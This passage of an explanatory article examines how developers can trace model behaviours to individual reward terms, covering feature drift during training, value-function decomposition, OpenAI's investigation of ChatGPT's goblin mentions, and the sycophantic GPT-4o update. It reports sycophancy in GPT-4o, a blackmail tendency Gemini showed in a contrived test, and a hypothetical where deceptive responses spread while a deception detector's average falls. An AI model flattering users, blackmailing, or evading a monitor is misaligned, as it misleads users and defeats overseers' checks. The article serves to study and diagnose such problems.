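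When all the layers were trained, transmission became important for some features. Its average size was 55% of the observed change for features that began with a positive correlation, but only 2% for those that began with a negative one. One feature's average activity fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Selection raised it by about 0.10, because responses with high activity became more common, but transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Fresh samples confirmed these opposite effects in all three runs.

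A developer who monitored only the average would have concluded that training discouraged this feature. If the feature had been a deception detector, deceptive responses could have become more common while its average fell. Scoring one fixed set of saved responses at every checkpoint would reveal the drift.

### Value functions split by reward term

Agents that learn a critic offer another way to trace a reward term. MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train the critic to predict the future return from each reward term separately. For any one policy, these predictions add up:

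Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₖQₖ(s, a)

The agent still chooses actions by the total, but a developer can see which rewards it expects from them.

The influence score has two versions. The ideal version is the distance between the optimal action under the full reward and the optimal action after removing term i and reoptimizing. This is a leave-one-out ablation measured state by state. Computing it for real agents would require retraining for every term, with several seeds in each arm.

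The practical version needs only one run. It compares the direction in which the critic would adjust the agent's current action with and without term i:

influence of i = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here λ is a step size, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and Q₋ᵢ is the total without term i. Because Q and Q₋ᵢ differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the score simplifies to λ|wᵢ| · ‖∇ₐQᵢ‖. The score therefore measures how steeply the term's predicted return changes with the action.

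The two versions can disagree even in a one-step task. Suppose the action is a single number a, and the terms are Q₁ = −10(a − 1)² and Q₂ = −(a + 1)². The best action is about 0.82, where the slopes of Q₁ and Q₂ are 3.6 and −3.6, so the single-run version gives the terms equal influence. But removing Q₁ would move the best action by 1.82, to −1, while removing Q₂ would move it by only 0.18, to 1. With two terms, the slopes always cancel at an optimum inside the allowed range, so the single-run version gives both terms equal influence even when removing one would change the action much more than removing the other.

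In longer tasks, the single-run version also does not account for how later behaviour would adapt. Each Qᵢ predicts rewards under the current policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn that reweighting these predictions does not show what a newly optimized policy would do. They use the single-run version in all their examples and do not compare it with retrained agents.

In one of those examples, a simulated two-legged robot moving among obstacles was rewarded for forward progress and penalised for falling. Early in training, the falling penalty had the highest influence score and the robot often stood still, which suggested that the penalty was discouraging exploration. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues retrained the agent with a penalty weight that started at 0.01 and gradually rose towards 1. Over ten trials, the retrained agents made significantly more forward progress early in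 training.

The critic's predictions also need checking against the rewards the agent receives. In a simulated landing task, the critic sometimes predicted a positive return from a crash penalty, which could never be positive. It also mispredicted the landing reward, because the simulator gave that reward many steps after touchdown and the agent could not observe how long it had been still. Adding that information raised the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns from 0.52 to 0.996 near the end of episodes.

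Standard GRPO has no critic, so this method does not apply directly to most of the language-model experiments described above. A developer can still log the advantage from each reward term, but only for the responses the model sampled.

### OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins

OpenAI's investigation of why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins shows how much a developer can learn from the records of ordinary training. OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, it looked at where the words occurred. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt with instructions to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

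This concentration narrowed the search but did not identify a reward. The prompt encourages whimsical language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask about fantasy more often. Either could produce many mentions of goblins even if training had never rewarded them.

OpenAI then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out among the training signals because it gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing responses to the same task controls for tasks that both mention goblins and earn high scores.

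The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to lean either way, 16 or more out of 21 would do so by chance about 1.3% of the time. The evidence may be weaker than this suggests, because the investigators looked at several signals and the datasets may not be independent. It may be stronger if there were many more datasets. The percentage also doesn't measure how large the differences were or how often the model produced creature words in each dataset. Both affect how much a reward changes the behaviour, as the example with summaries shows.

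The audit is therefore strong evidence that the Nerdy reward favoured the habit, but it doesn't measure how much of the habit the reward produced. It also doesn't explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy personality, since the reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI tracked how often the model used creature words during training, both with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Shared weights would produce this pattern if the reward raised the log-odds of creature words equally in both contexts, because doubling the odds of a rare word roughly doubles its rate, whatever the starting rate. But another influence present in both contexts, such as a general reward for vivid writing, could have the same effect. Training a copy from an early checkpoint without the Nerdy reward would distinguish between these explanations.

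OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. The reward makes creature words more common in the model's responses, and some of those responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given text. The next model then starts out using these words more often. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

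Fine-tuning on model outputs may pass on a habit without making it grow. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* describes small experiments in which models were repeatedly fine-tuned on their predecessors' outputs. The experiments mostly found no lasting amplification of traits, defined as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Where a trait did grow, the text tended to become less coherent. The measurements were noisy, with only 12 test prompts per trait, and the researchers are unsure whether the result holds for the largest models. The result suggests that reinforcement learning is a likelier source of growth in OpenAI's loop, and that fine-tuning passes the gains from one model to the next.

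### What the goblin fix could not separate

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. The fall is weak evidence about training because, given the earlier figures, removing its system prompt from 2.5% of responses could eliminate up to two thirds of mentions without any change to the model. GPT-5.5, which began training before OpenAI found the cause, provides better evidence. It never launched with the personality, yet even without the Nerdy prompt it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had first drawn attention to it.

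For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and also filtered examples containing them out of the training data. If the goblins disappear from future models, either change could be responsible. OpenAI reports no retraining in which it removed only the reward. Four arms would separate the two changes:

| | Unfiltered data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy reward kept | original training | effect of the filter alone |
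| Nerdy reward removed | effect of the reward alone | OpenAI's fix |

The filter may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up from fine-tuning data, including confusion about dates and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out examples of a trait often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but dropping the same prompts did not, so something in the remaining responses still carried the traits.

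Mentions of goblins may be easier to filter out than date confusion, because a program can search for the word. But the filtered data could still include many other responses from the same goblin-prone model, with similarly whimsical metaphors. A developer could test this by filtering out the creature words in one arm and replacing the model that wrote the responses in another.

Such experiments could use a smaller model, though it might not pick up the habit in the same way. They would need many test responses because the word is rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a mention rate of 0.1% from 0.2%, an experimenter needs about 23,500 responses from each model, as well as several training runs per arm.

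The test prompts also have to leave out any instruction that suppresses the habit. OpenAI added one to Codex, its coding tool, as a temporary fix for GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction prohibits talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Counting mentions of goblins in Codex after that change would measure how well the model follows the instruction, and the habit could be as strong as before.

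### A restraint that weakened in GPT-4o

A reward can also contribute to a behaviour by weakening another reward that had prevented it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

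Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than an honest one, and user ratings score it 0.3 higher. With a weight of 1 on each, the honest answer's total reward is 0.1 higher. If the weight on user ratings rises above about 1.33 while the other stays at 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total. An audit like the one for goblins would find this cause, because the user-rating term clearly gives higher scores to flattery.

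The penalty on flattery can also weaken when no reward term favours flattery. Suppose training divides advantages by the standard deviation of the total reward, as GRPO does, and a new reward for fresh information doubles that deviation. If the new term is unrelated to flattery, the average advantage of honest answers over flattering ones falls by about half. Flattery could then spread if the old penalty had only just kept it down, for example against pressure from another part of training. Someone auditing the new term would find no preference for flattery and might rule it out as the cause.

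OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that the combination may have caused the problem. Withdrawing the update restored the earlier model but undid all the changes together, so it could not show which mattered. To separate the two mechanisms, a developer could retrain the model twice. The first run would omit the user ratings, and the second would keep them but raise the primary reward's weight until its average advantage against flattery matches the old level. If flattery disappears in the first run but persists in the second, the preference in the user ratings is the more likely cause. If it disappears in both, restoring the balance between the rewards is enough, and the developer can keep the user ratings.
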